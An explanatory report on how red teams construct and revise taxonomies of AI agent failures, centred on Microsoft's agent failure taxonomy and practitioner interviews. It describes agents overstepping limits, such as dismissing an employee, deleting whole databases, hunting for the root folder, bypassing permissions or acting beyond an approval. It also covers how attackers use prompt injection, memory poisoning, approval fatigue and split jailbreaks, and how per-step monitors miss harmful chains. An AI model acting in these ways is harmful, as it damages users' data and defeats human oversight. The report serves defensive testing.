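# How red teams build, check and update taxonomies of AI agent failures

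## What is a failure taxonomy for AI agents, and what is it for?

A failure taxonomy is an organised set of the ways a kind of system can fail, with a definition of each and rules for telling similar ones apart. This report covers failures of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools, often over many steps and with a memory of earlier work. The Microsoft AI Red Team published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025 and revised it in June 2026.

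A red team deliberately tries to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Each engagement is a bounded test of one system and produces loose observations. For example, one assistant sent a file it should have kept, and another deleted a folder nobody mentioned. A failure mode is a distinct way a system can fail. With a list of defined failure modes, a team can decide whether observations from two products show the same failure.

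### Why an agent is harder to test than a chatbot

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of discretionary actions. An agent's output is often an action that changes a mailbox, a database or a server, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it.

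A chatbot tester can learn a good deal by judging answers one at a time, but judging an agent's actions one at a time can miss the failure altogether. In an example from *SafetyDrift* (2026), reading an internal document is safe and sending an email is safe, but reading a document that contains passwords and then sending an email can be a leak. The paper defines this formally using a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and their results. The verdict on action aₜ in its immediate context is written safe(aₜ | contextₜ). "Safety drift" occurs when that verdict is "true" at every step t but the trace as a whole violates a safety property, so a monitor that checks each step separately will pass every step.

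Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, built 2,653 test cases around this problem. Each case hides a harmful objective inside an ordinary-looking job, such as debugging or maintenance, and breaks it into steps that look legitimate one by one. They then ran the same models inside different agent frameworks. One coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, completed the harmful objective in 57.8% of cases under Claude Code, 64.1% under OpenClaw and 74.7% under IFlow. Which framework was safer also depended on the model. Kimi-K2's rate rose from 24.6% under Claude Code to 71.1% under OpenClaw, while its successor Kimi-K2.5's fell from 78.3% to 50.0%. Another AI model judged which runs counted as harmful, and most of the tested models were openly available ones, so the absolute rates deserve some caution. The gaps between frameworks are more useful, because they mean that a safety test of the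 model alone doesn't settle how the finished agent will behave.

Microsoft's red team reports the same pattern from live systems in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). The team describes chains of small escalations whose combined outcome called for human review, even though no single step clearly did.

Much of what goes wrong in agents passes through a handful of features, and the names for them recur in every taxonomy.

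*Indirect prompt injection* means instructions hidden in outside content, such as a web page or an email, that an agent reads and follows. It works because the model receives the user's instructions and the outside content as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Microsoft calls it cross-domain prompt injection (XPIA).

*Memory* is whatever an agent stores about its user, its task or its surroundings and recalls later. It makes the agent more useful, but it also lets a single hostile message affect later sessions. Planting hostile content in an agent's memory is called memory poisoning.

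*Human approval steps*, also called human-in-the-loop or HitL controls, are points at which a person must confirm an action before the agent takes it. NIST lists approval of consequential actions as one way to oversee agents. Approval steps fail if the agent can bypass them, or if people get so many requests that they approve them without reading them.

*The Model Context Protocol (MCP)* is a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The model reads a description of each tool in ordinary language, so a malicious description can steer the agent without any malicious code. Microsoft counts 99 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025.

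### One failure, described five ways

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that can read messages, open files and send replies. A stranger sends a message containing a disguised instruction to forward a confidential file. The assistant reads the message while sorting the inbox and forwards the file. People describing this event might mean different things by "the failure".

| Level | In this example | What a list sorted this way is good for |
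|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model doesn't separate instructions from data, and the assistant may send files outside the company unasked | Deciding what to repair |
| Attack technique | Indirect prompt injection by email | Writing tests, recognising attackers |
| Failure mode | The assistant carries out a stranger's instruction as if its user had given it | Reviewing a design, comparing products |
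| Effect | A confidential file reaches an outside address | Judging severity, responding to incidents |
| Harm | A competitor learns the company's bid, and the company loses the contract | Risk reporting, regulation, liability |

A change at one level need not change the others. If the assistant had picked the wrong "Anna" from the address book, the effect and the harm might be identical, but there would be no attacker and no technique, so a list of attack techniques would not include the event. NIST's notice has a separate heading for such cases, in which an uncompromised model endangers confidentiality, availability or integrity through its own behaviour. One technique can also lead to many effects. For example, the hidden instruction could have told the assistant to delete the file instead.

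Feng and colleagues sort every case by both harmful outcome and attack strategy, with ten categories for each. They do this because an outcome can result from different strategies, and a strategy can lead to many outcomes. This creates a hundred combinations to fill, and they deliberately included fewer cases for some because those combinations produce few realistic ones.

The levels also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Someone testing the model would call "obeys text inside an email" the failure mode, while someone testing the whole assistant would call it a cause, and the failure mode would be that the assistant acts for the wrong person. If a taxonomy doesn't specify which system it describes, it will collect entries from both levels, and two people can correctly file the same event in different places. The choice of level also depends on the reader, because a developer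 who learns only that "data exfiltration" occurred knows how bad the failure was but not what to change.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

The distinction between a failure mode and its effects predates AI. *FMEA*, a guide from the American Society for Quality (ASQ), dates failure mode and effects analysis to the US military of the 1940s. A team from several departments sets the scope of the analysis and lists the functions of each part. For each function, the team identifies the ways the part could fail to perform it. It then traces the consequences of each failure mode, rates their severity and looks for root causes. ASQ calls identifying failure modes the most important step in the procedure.

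*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the columns to AI. The component is the training process meant to align a model with human wishes. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share those wishes. The cause is that training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers, and the effect is that the system takes harmful actions nobody prompted.

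Most versions go on to rank the failure modes. As IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* sets out, the team rates each one on three scales and multiplies:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Each scale usually runs from 1 to 10, so the product lies between 1 and 1,000. PTC's *RPNs* explains that the detection scale is reversed, with a 10 given to the failure that people are least likely to catch.

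Invented ratings for the email assistant show how the scoring works. Forwarding a confidential file on a stranger's orders gets severity 9, occurrence 4 and detection 8, since nobody sees the message go out. Multiplied together, these give 288. Proposing the wrong time for a meeting gets 3, 8 and 2, which gives 48, so the team works on the leak first. If it adds an approval step that shows the user the recipient and the file name, and detection falls from 8 to 3, the leak's score drops to 108. That would pass in ASQ's own worked example, a tablet-packaging line where the manufacturer treated anything above 125 as too high.

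Multiplying the three ratings can give misleading results. Wiping a mailbox (9 × 2 × 3) and filing mail in the wrong folder (3 × 9 × 2) both score 54, though a team shouldn't treat them alike. The ratings are ranks, so a severity of 8 isn't measurably twice a severity of 4, and the product has no clear meaning. Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*, a trade guide, reports that the car industry's joint handbook of 2019 replaced the product with lookup tables for this sort of reason. ASQ adds that missing data often makes the ratings themselves unreliable. This problem is worse for agents than for tablet packaging. A factory can count how often a seal breaks, but past frequency is a poor guide to an agent's "occurrence" rating because an attacker looks for a failure that works and then repeats it.

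People who adapt the method to agents have changed the formula or left it out. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) ranks failures by severity × probability × exposure. Dropping detection makes sense there, because a monitor has already caught the failures and the ranking is for deciding which ones a human should look at first. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a 2025 Microsoft whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, is described as a failure mode and effects analysis but has no scores. The fields for each entry are its description, impact, effects, likely location and sample scenarios.

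### What a red team does with the list

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system and asks how each could fail, while threat modelling starts from the design and asks who could attack it, where, and with what result. A failure taxonomy gives threat modellers a list of failures to consider. Microsoft advises builders to ask, for each category, whether the failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it.

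A red team's most immediate use for a taxonomy is planning. An engagement lasts a limited time, and testers left to themselves tend to return to the attacks they know. To counter this, a team can use a coverage matrix, which is a grid with failure modes down one side and systems or engagements along the other. Microsoft tells red teams to add the seven categories it introduced in 2026 to their matrices, and to make four of them mandatory for any agent that touches production data or is open to outside input. When it announced the 2025 version, Microsoft also suggested using the taxonomy to generate whole attack sequences, so that testers imitate a real attacker from entry to outcome.

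After the engagement, the same grid records what the team tried. An empty cell can mean that nobody tested that class of failure, that someone tested it and found nothing, or that it can't occur in that product. If the grid doesn't distinguish these cases, an untested system will look sound. A filled cell is also ambiguous, because the team marks it the same way after one quick attempt as after a week of work.

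Shared categories also let a team compare findings across products. If five assistants built by different groups all let an outsider's text trigger an action, the fix probably belongs in their common platform, but that would be hard to see if each group reported the bug under a different name. The categories also help the team brief people who weren't involved in finding the failures. Microsoft names three such audiences for its taxonomy: engineers who design agents, security and safety staff who test them, and risk managers who need an overview.

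### The forerunners of 2019 and 2020

Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made a list of this kind before agents were a product. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 17 failures of machine-learning systems. More than 200 papers on attacks against such systems had appeared in two years, and the group wanted engineers, lawyers and policymakers to have common names for what the papers described. Eleven of the failures are intentional, meaning that an attacker causes them, for example by poisoning the training data or copying a model by querying it. The other six are unintentional, such as a system disrupting its surroundings while pursuing its goal.

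For each intentional failure on the list, the group noted whether the attack broke a conventional rule of access. In seven of the eleven it did not, since the attacker only sent inputs that the system was built to accept. This helps explain why ordinary security categories fitted so badly. The group worked with Microsoft teams and 23 external partners to see how people would use the list, and found that software developers and lawyers kept translating the new failures into familiar ones such as data theft. Microsoft then built the taxonomy into its development process and gave its incident responders a rating scale for the new kinds of vulnerability.

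The list also mixed failures with their causes and with attack techniques. Pai (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, observed that many entries were failure modes of machine-learning components, while others belonged to the process of developing those components and so were potential causes of the failures. For example, incomplete testing (entry 17) may well cause a deployed system to fail, but it isn't itself a way of failing. Another entry, "poisoning attack", names a technique. Microsoft still used the list to sort incoming reports, but the mixture would matter a great deal to anyone counting how often each failure occurs.

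The next list, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, uses only one level, arranging attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's tactics and techniques. Microsoft, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations released it in October 2020. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) gives the reasons for the matrix and its layout. Of 28 businesses that the company surveyed, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The matrix copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour, because the security analysts who would have to defend those systems already knew it. Microsoft and MITRE initially filled the matrix with attacks that they had vetted as effective against systems in production.

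That choice gave analysts something they could use immediately, but it left out the unintentional half of the 2019 list, because a failure without an attacker doesn't fit under any attack technique. The matrix became MITRE ATLAS with its second version in spring 2021 (Eidson, *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*). MITRE extended it to generative AI in November 2023 (MITRE, 2023), and its maintainers have kept updating it. Microsoft presents its 2025 agent taxonomy as the continuation of both lists, and that taxonomy again includes failures both with and without an attacker.

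## How did Microsoft's red team build its first taxonomy?

Bryan and colleagues started by defining "agent", because people in the industry disagreed about what the word meant. They used the World Economic Forum's definition, "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals". Read literally, this definition includes thermostats, and it doesn't help testers much because it doesn't name any part of an agent that could fail.

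### Deciding which systems to include

The team worked out the taxonomy's scope in two stages. It first held what it calls systematic interviews with outside practitioners who were developing agents or agent frameworks (software others use to build agents). It then consulted groups across Microsoft, including the research divisions, the Security Response Center, the Office of Responsible AI and several product groups that had their own agents.

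The systems that came up ranged from single agents that follow fixed steps at a user's request to groups of agents that respond to events without waiting for a user and choose most of their own steps. The team therefore broke the definition down into five capabilities. It expected most agents to have some or all of these capabilities and failures to arise in them.

| Capability | Meaning | A failure mode that depends on it |
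|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Making decisions and acting alone to reach an objective | Excessive agency: the agent makes a decision that nobody meant to leave to it |
| Environment observation | Taking in information about its surroundings | Indirect prompt injection (XPIA): the agent obeys instructions hidden in what it reads |
| Environment interaction | Changing its surroundings | Insufficient isolation: code that the agent writes and runs reaches a database outside its task |
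| Memory | Keeping information about the user, the task or the surroundings | Memory poisoning: an attacker's text stays in memory and steers later work |
| Collaboration | Working with other agents | Agent impersonation: a hostile agent passes itself off as a trusted one |

The descriptions of the entries support the pairings of capabilities with failure modes in the last column, but Bryan and colleagues don't make these pairings themselves. The capabilities take the place of the parts and functions in an ordinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team can list a capability and still miss some of its failures. For example, "environment observation" is broad enough to include an agent reading a screen, but the first version had no category for attacks through on-screen content. Microsoft added one in 2026.

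The team also described six common patterns of agent system. User-driven systems start work when a user asks, and event-driven systems act when they detect an event. Declarative systems follow a path the user set, while evaluative systems have a goal and more freedom in how they reach it. User-collaborative systems work alongside a person and may ask for input. Multi-agent systems divide the work among agents. These agents may follow a lead agent (hierarchical), try to reach consensus as equals (collaborative) or belong to separate systems (distributive).

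One system can fit several patterns. The whitepaper gives the example of a system that investigates security alerts. Its three agents monitor the output of security tools, link new alerts to remembered ones and move important incidents up the human analysts' queue. The system is therefore event-driven, evaluative and multi-agent. Bryan and colleagues included both patterns already in use and patterns that developers only intended to build, and they don't claim the list of six is complete.

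### Looking for failures

After settling the scope, the team reviewed existing agents, frameworks and architectures. Testers tried to make running systems fail. The team also read code and threat models to find possible failures, and brought in Microsoft's security and responsible-AI specialists for other points of view. To anticipate future systems, it talked to researchers designing them and read published work on agents and their security.

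The whitepaper lists 13 related works, including an earlier catalogue of agent threats from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Bryan and colleagues say these works influenced theirs, so any agreement between Microsoft's categories and OWASP's isn't independent confirmation of either.

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had run over 80 operations to test more than 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Many of the same people wrote the agent taxonomy. The paper sorts the products into models and into systems such as copilots, plugins and other apps, so its total doesn't show how many were agents.

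### The 27 failure modes

Bryan and colleagues sort the 27 entries in the whitepaper's overview table along two axes. The first separates security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which affect whether the system behaves responsibly and typically harm users or society. The second separates novel failures, which are unique to agents, from existing ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

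| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | *4 entries:* harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios; intra-agent responsible AI issues; organisational knowledge loss; prioritisation leading to user safety issues | *6 entries:* agent compromise; agent flow manipulation; agent impersonation; agent injection; agent provisioning poisoning; multi-agent jailbreaks |
| **Existing** | *7 entries:* bias amplification; hallucinations; insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent; insufficient transparency and accountability; misinterpretation of instructions; parasocial relationships; user impersonation | *10 entries:* excessive agency; function compromise and malicious functions; human-in-the-loop bypass; incorrect permissions; insufficient isolation; loss of data provenance; memory poisoning and theft; resource exhaustion; targeted knowledge base poisoning; XPIA |

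The novel security failures are mostly ways of corrupting a group of agents. In *agent compromise*, an attacker changes an existing agent by giving it new instructions or replacing its model. In *agent injection*, the attacker adds a new agent. If the agents decide by consensus, ten extra agents with identical instructions can swing every decision. In *agent impersonation*, the added agent copies the name of an existing one, so work meant for the original goes to the copy. Bryan and colleagues expect all six failures in this cell to occur in multi-agent systems. A company with a single email assistant would therefore look for most of its security failures among the "existing" ones.

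The novel safety failures need no attacker. In one example of *prioritisation leading to user safety issues*, an agent has to keep adding records to a nearly full database, so it deletes all the old records to make room. In *harms of allocation*, an agent that schedules meetings for a global company has no rule for balancing people's time. It favours staff in the United States and gives people elsewhere worse working hours. In *organisational knowledge loss*, a company hands its bookkeeping to an agent, the supplier goes out of business, and nobody left at the company knows how to produce the accounts. Bryan and colleagues call this a subset of overreliance on AI. People can also rely too heavily on a chatbot, so it is debatable whether this entry belongs among the novel failures.

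Two of the existing failures, both involving the human approval step, show how the security and safety columns differ. *Human-in-the-loop bypass* is a security failure. For example, an attacker makes the agent send so many approval requests that the tired user stops reading them and approves a malicious one. *Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent* is a safety failure. For example, an agent asks to send an email without stating the recipients or contents, and the user's approval sends a sensitive document to the wrong people.

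The 2025 grid divides failures into security and safety by the kind of loss, so accidents appear in both columns. *Excessive agency* is in the security column, although its example has no attacker. A manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and an agent with full access to the personnel system dismisses the employee. *Loss of data provenance* is in the same column, and in its example the marking on classified data gets lost as agents pass the data along, so a user sees data they shouldn't. In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues had instead divided failures by whether someone caused them on purpose.

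Some entries overlap, and although they have definitions and examples, there are no rules for choosing between them. A *multi-agent jailbreak* spreads an attack across several agents so that only the last one receives the complete text that defeats its safeguards. Bryan and colleagues give its main impact as agent compromise, which is itself an entry, so a tester could reasonably file such a case under either name. Failures that involve no attacker can overlap too. In the example for *misinterpretation of instructions*, a user asks an agent to get rid of one record and the agent deletes the whole table. That could also fall under excessive agency or, if the agent was trying to free up space, under prioritisation.

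### What each entry contains

Bryan and colleagues promise the same five fields for every failure mode, but only the ten novel entries have all five. The 17 existing entries leave out impact, effects and likely location. They do give a description, a scenario and a reason why the risk is greater in agents. For *parasocial relationships*, in which a user forms an unhealthy attachment to an agent, the reason is that memory and personalisation make them more likely.

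The "effects" field should show how the failures' consequences differ. Bryan and colleagues define eight effects, such as user harm, denial of service and erosion of trust. But they list the same six effects for all six novel security failures, so a team can't use the field to decide which of those failures to deal with first. One of the eight effects, "impact outside intended environment", doesn't appear under any entry.

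Some of the names are also inconsistent. The overview table lists "memory poisoning and theft", but the detailed entry is called "memory poisoning" and doesn't describe theft. "Function compromise and malicious functions" in the table becomes "tool compromise" in the detailed entries. A reader can match the names, but a team that copies both lists into a tracking system may end up with duplicate categories.

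The whitepaper groups its suggested mitigations into seven general areas and has no field for them in the taxonomy's entries, although Microsoft's launch post promises mitigations for each category of harm. One area is identity. If every agent has its own identifier, logs can show which agent did what, and each can have separate permissions. Another is control over the agent's flow, which means using fixed rules to ensure that security checks run and to limit the tools available in some situations. The whitepaper mentions some of the failures that each area addresses, but developers have to match most failures to mitigations themselves.

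### When did the interviews happen?

Microsoft has given three accounts of how it built this taxonomy, and they differ. According to the whitepaper, the team began with interviews to learn what current and future agents look like, then set the scope before testing and reviewing systems.

In the launch post, Microsoft gives the reverse order. It says the red team first catalogued failures it had found by testing the company's own agents, and internal groups then vetted and refined the taxonomy. In this account, the interviews came last, to make the result useful outside Microsoft and to "polish the taxonomy further". The whitepaper's abstract gives a third account, which attributes the taxonomy to work with stakeholders inside the company and doesn't mention interviews.

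In June 2026, Microsoft called the first version "largely forward-looking" and said it was based on practitioner interviews, threat modelling across the company and the red team's "early operational experience". That gives testing a smaller role than the 2025 launch post did, where Microsoft stressed that the taxonomy rested on concrete and realistic failures. Both descriptions could be true of different entries. Each also suited its occasion, since Microsoft was introducing the taxonomy in 2025 and explaining in 2026 why it needed revision.

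The order matters because it changes what the interviews are evidence for. If a builder describes their agents before any list of failures exists, they may mention designs and kinds of failure that the red team has never seen. Those answers can add to the taxonomy, but they can't confirm its entries, because the builder hasn't seen the list.

An interviewer who brings a draft learns whether builders understand the entries, whether they recognise them from their own work and what they think is missing. But seeing the draft also influences their answers. They may not think of failures it leaves out, and their agreement that a category sounds sensible doesn't show that the failure occurs.

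Microsoft's 2019 list of machine-learning failures is a clear case of the second kind. Siva Kumar and colleagues already had an initial version when they studied how people would use it. Their main reported result was that readers confused the new failures with familiar attacks, so they explained throughout the document how machine-learning failures differ from ordinary software failures. Those explanations were a useful improvement, but they give little help in judging whether the list had the right failures on it.

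If the whitepaper's order is correct, outsiders helped decide which systems the agent taxonomy should cover. A company whose agents look nothing like Microsoft's would then have some reason to expect the taxonomy to fit its own designs. If the launch post's order is correct, the categories came mainly from Microsoft's products, and outsiders commented on a nearly finished version.

The two accounts could both be true if the team spoke to outsiders twice, or if the same conversations covered both the scope and the draft. Microsoft doesn't report either. The whitepaper is more detailed, and its order is plausible because a team needs some idea of what an agent is before it can choose systems to review. But the launch post is equally clear about the purpose of the interviews, so the conflict is unresolved.

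Researchers outside Microsoft have gone further than the company in describing the taxonomy as a set of predictions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who derived their own taxonomy from 695 documented incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, say that Microsoft's team assembled its failure modes from threat modelling, "anticipating failures rather than observing them". This is too strong, because Bryan and colleagues say that they actively tested systems to make them fail. But it is close to what a reader can verify, since the whitepaper includes only one experiment, on memory poisoning in a test email assistant, and presents no observed cases for the other entries.

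### What Microsoft didn't disclose

Microsoft had been more open about an earlier set of interviews. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) asked 28 organisations how they protected their machine-learning systems and found that 25 lacked the right tools.

| Detail | 2020 interviews | 2025 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 28 organisations | Not given |
| Participants | At each organisation, the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security | Outside practitioners developing agents and frameworks |
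| Selection | Organisations with fairly mature machine-learning work | Not given |
| Size and field | 18 organisations with over 1,000 employees and 10 smaller ones; 22 of the 28 in security-sensitive fields | Not given |
| Questions | Three reported: how the organisation builds its machine-learning systems, whether it secures them today, and which attack on a list of 11 would affect it most | Not given |
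| Analysis | Counts and quotations, with no coding method | Not given |
| Limits of the sample | No start-ups; mostly US and European organisations; questions only about deliberate attacks | Not given |

The 2020 paper gives enough detail for readers to check its results. The figure of 25 out of 28 comes from its introduction, but the detailed findings give 22 out of 25, because three government organisations didn't answer the question satisfactorily. Both figures support the same conclusion. Readers can't check the 2025 interviews in this way. Bryan and colleagues thank 19 people, one of them also an author, for discussions that shaped the whitepaper, but don't say whether any of them were interviewees.

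They also don't say how they turned the answers into categories, or how they settled any disagreements within the team about whether an answer described a new failure or a version of an old one. They call the interviews "systematic", which could mean that everyone got the same questions, that the team chose interviewees by a rule, or only that the interviews were thorough.

The most serious gap is probably that the taxonomy doesn't link its entries to their sources. A failure that testers produced in a running agent has happened at least once, one they found by reading a design could happen if they understood the design correctly, and one that came from a conversation about future systems is a prediction. All three can belong in a taxonomy, but a team deciding what to test first would want to know which kind each entry is.

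Only a few entries indicate what evidence is behind them. Memory poisoning has its experiment, and footnotes cite a research paper for *resource exhaustion* and Microsoft's own responsible-AI standard for *harms of allocation*. The sample scenarios illustrate the definitions and don't report incidents. The grid's labels don't show whether anyone has seen a failure in an agent. "Existing" means that the failure has occurred in other AI systems, and "novel" means that it hasn't occurred in generative AI without agents.

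Bryan and colleagues make a few comparisons in words instead of assigning FMEA scores. They think agent impersonation will probably do less damage than agent compromise, and they call XPIA "potentially the most significant failure mode".

Two weeks after the taxonomy was published, Pete Bryan, who led it, named four "more immediate challenges": agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, human-in-the-loop bypass and memory poisoning (Lemos, 2025, *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk*). This list is the nearest thing to a ranking of the failures. Three of the four are "existing" failures. Bryan based the choice on the team's research and its experience with agents in development, and gave no figures.

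Leaving out severity scores is defensible. Bryan told Lemos that the most important failures for a company depend on the agents it uses, and he advised developers to set priorities through threat modelling. Insufficient isolation might be disastrous in an agent that runs code next to a customer database but trivial in one that can only read a public calendar, so a single score for both would mislead. But Microsoft also didn't publish how many systems the team tested or in how many it found each failure, and this argument doesn't justify leaving out those numbers.

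The limitations Bryan and colleagues state concern the taxonomy's contents. They say that the list isn't exhaustive and that not every failure will apply to every agent. They also leave out failures that an agent inherits from its underlying model, unless its work as an agent adds something new. They include hallucination, for instance, because an agent may act on a false statement without a person checking it. In the whitepaper's scenario, an agent running a laboratory experiment invents a melting point that is too high and damages the equipment. Offensive text that a model produces in an ordinary conversation would fall outside the taxonomy, so a red team testing a complete product needs another list for such failures.

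## What do interviews with outside practitioners contribute?

A company's internal red team can only test agents it has access to, which are mostly the company's own. Practitioners elsewhere can describe failures in architectures the company doesn't use and in designs that people are still planning. They also know about failures in how an organisation runs its agents, and about near misses, where someone caught the problem before it did damage. Microsoft disclosed little about its own interviews, but several groups of researchers have since published interviews with people who build agents, which give a better idea of what interviews can reveal.

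### What builders of agents report

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 agents that were serving real users. They also surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or in a pilot. Three reliability problems recurred in the interviews. Teams lacked tests that covered their tasks, so they relied on experts to review the output. Agents made more mistakes as tasks became more complex. Connecting an agent to older systems, with their existing security and compliance rules, restricted what it could do.

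None of these could go into a failure taxonomy as it stands. Missing tests explain why failures go unnoticed, "getting things wrong" covers almost anything, and the trouble with older systems is mainly an obstacle to deployment. The paper's appendix has a more useful detail. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, and found that the agent could get around them when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. This might fit under *incorrect permissions* in Microsoft's taxonomy, and it gives testers a specific condition to reproduce.

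The interviews also show what kinds of agents people were running. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a workflow that developers had set in advance, and only one agent explored freely, inside a sandbox. These details would help a red team decide which failures to test first, although the last interview took place in November 2025 and agents have changed a lot since then. Pan and colleagues also warn against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common anything is.

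Some failures are hard to find by testing an agent once. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering. Interviewees described agents that planned and used tools differently after the provider updated the model, although the team had not changed its own code, prompts or tools. Tests passed before such an update may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves afterwards. Pan and colleagues had heard something similar from a team that kept old models running because newer ones could break its agent's workflow.

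Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM and identified ten risks. An existing catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas, didn't fully cover three of them: agents breaking the written rules for what they may do, errors that build up over many steps, and delays that do the same. Before the interviews, the developers filled in a questionnaire listing risks from the Atlas, which makes the overlap with the Atlas less informative. The three additions are more convincing because the questionnaire is unlikely to have suggested them.

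One of the IBM developers also described what sounds like a near miss. The company's cybersecurity team had flagged the developer's agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a machine. If nothing was lost, an event like this may never appear in a public incident report, so an interview could be the only way outsiders learn of it.

### Whom to recruit

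People in different jobs see different parts of a failure, so a red team should recruit from several of them.

| Role | What they are likely to know | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of agent frameworks | How many different teams put agents together, which default settings they keep, what features are coming | What happens after a customer deploys the agent |
| Deployers | The agent's real permissions, the older systems it connects to, the workarounds staff have invented | Whether other companies have the same problem |
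| Security staff | Blocked actions, attempted misuse, controls that colleagues switch off | Failures without an attacker |
| Incident responders | The order of events, what the logs recorded, how someone noticed | Failures that nobody reported |

The published studies mostly interviewed people who build agents. Lyu and colleagues' 20 interviewees were 12 applied scientists, five managers and three infrastructure engineers, while Pan and colleagues spoke to engineers and technical leads. The teams in Pan and colleagues' study prioritized output quality over security, and six of them handled security by giving the agent read-only access. A red team that interviewed only people like these would probably hear about many reliability failures and few attacks.

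Researchers often find interviewees by snowball sampling, in which each participant suggests others. This is quick, but people tend to recommend colleagues who work as they do. Pan and colleagues started with large technology companies in their own network, then deliberately looked for other applications, company sizes and regions. A red team could do this by making a grid of roles and types of agent, and recruiting until every important cell has at least one interviewee.

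### Asking about one failure

Most of these studies use semi-structured interviews, which cover the same main topics with everyone but let the interviewer follow up on unexpected answers. Lyu and colleagues drafted their interview guide from 16 papers and industry reports, had five researchers revise it, and tested it in a pilot interview. Pan and colleagues ranked their 11 topics by priority so that even a half-hour conversation would cover the most important ones. They asked whether the team had abandoned a prototype, and why. The answers are needed for a failure taxonomy because an unreleased agent won't cause a public incident.

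It is better to ask practitioners about one event than to ask a general question such as "What are the main risks of agents?", which tends to produce opinions, many of which the interviewee will have read somewhere. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures people experience when they delegate work to agents, has a good example of the wording. It asks for the most recent occurrence: what the person was trying to accomplish, what the agent did and what went wrong. Asking for the most recent case also discourages people from choosing their most dramatic story.

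Participants in that study read the name, definition and an example of each failure before they answered. This works for finding out whether people have encountered a known failure, but a red team looking for unknown ones should wait to show its draft taxonomy until the interviewee has finished describing what happened. It can then ask where the event belongs in the draft.

Another problem is that people remember their work as more orderly than it was. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) read each person's published papers and dataset descriptions before the interview, then asked about the decisions behind them. For an agent failure, the equivalent documents are the trace, the support ticket and any report written afterwards. If the company won't share these documents outside the company, the interviewee can still open them during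 the call and check each answer.

Lee and colleagues had each developer draw a bow-tie diagram of one risk. The diagram has the risk in the middle, its causes and the controls that prevent them on one side, and its consequences and the controls that limit them on the other. The diagram is useful for a taxonomy because it separates causes, failures and effects, which people usually mix together when they tell a story.

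The interviewer also has to agree on confidentiality before the practitioner gives an account. Pan and colleagues let participants choose between a recording and written notes, and published only anonymised results, with similar cases merged. Lyu and colleagues withheld a few findings and didn't say what four of the agents were for. Such restrictions do little harm to a taxonomy, since an entry needs the design features that made a failure possible but not the company's name.

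### An invented example

In this invented case, a hospital group uses an agent to order supplies. An operations engineer tells an interviewer that the agent "got a quantity wrong" and bought 400 boxes of gloves instead of 40. A warehouse clerk saw the confirmation and cancelled the order, so nobody filed a report. So far, this sounds like an ordinary model error. The interviewer asks the engineer to go through the trace.

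| Follow-up question | What the engineer finds | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the manager approve? | 40 boxes from the usual supplier, with the item, price and quantity all visible | The approval request was clear |
| What happened between the approval and the order? | The usual supplier had run out. The agent found another, which sold gloves in cases of ten boxes, and ordered 40 cases | The agent changed its plan after the approval |
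| Why didn't the manager get a second request? | The software stores approvals by task number, so any later order for that task counts as approved | Part of the cause is in the approval software |
| Did anyone outside the company steer the agent? | There is no sign of it | The failure doesn't need an attacker |
| Has the agent done this before? | Two earlier orders also went to a substitute supplier without a new approval, both for the right quantity | The failure can happen without visible damage |

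The candidate failure mode is *approval carried over to a changed action*. The agent does something materially different from what a person approved, and the system accepts the old approval. Four conditions make this possible:

- The system has a human approval step.
- The agent can change its plan after approval.
- The system attaches the approval to the task instead of the exact action.
- Nothing compares the approved action with the one the agent carries out.

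The wrong quantity isn't part of the definition, because the two earlier orders failed in the same way with the right quantity. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy has two entries about approval, but neither is an obvious match, because this case had no attacker and the approval request was clear. The red team may decide later that the case is a variant of human-in-the-loop bypass. Either way, it can use the conditions to build a test that makes the first supplier unavailable after the approval and checks whether the agent asks for approval again.

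### How many interviews are enough?

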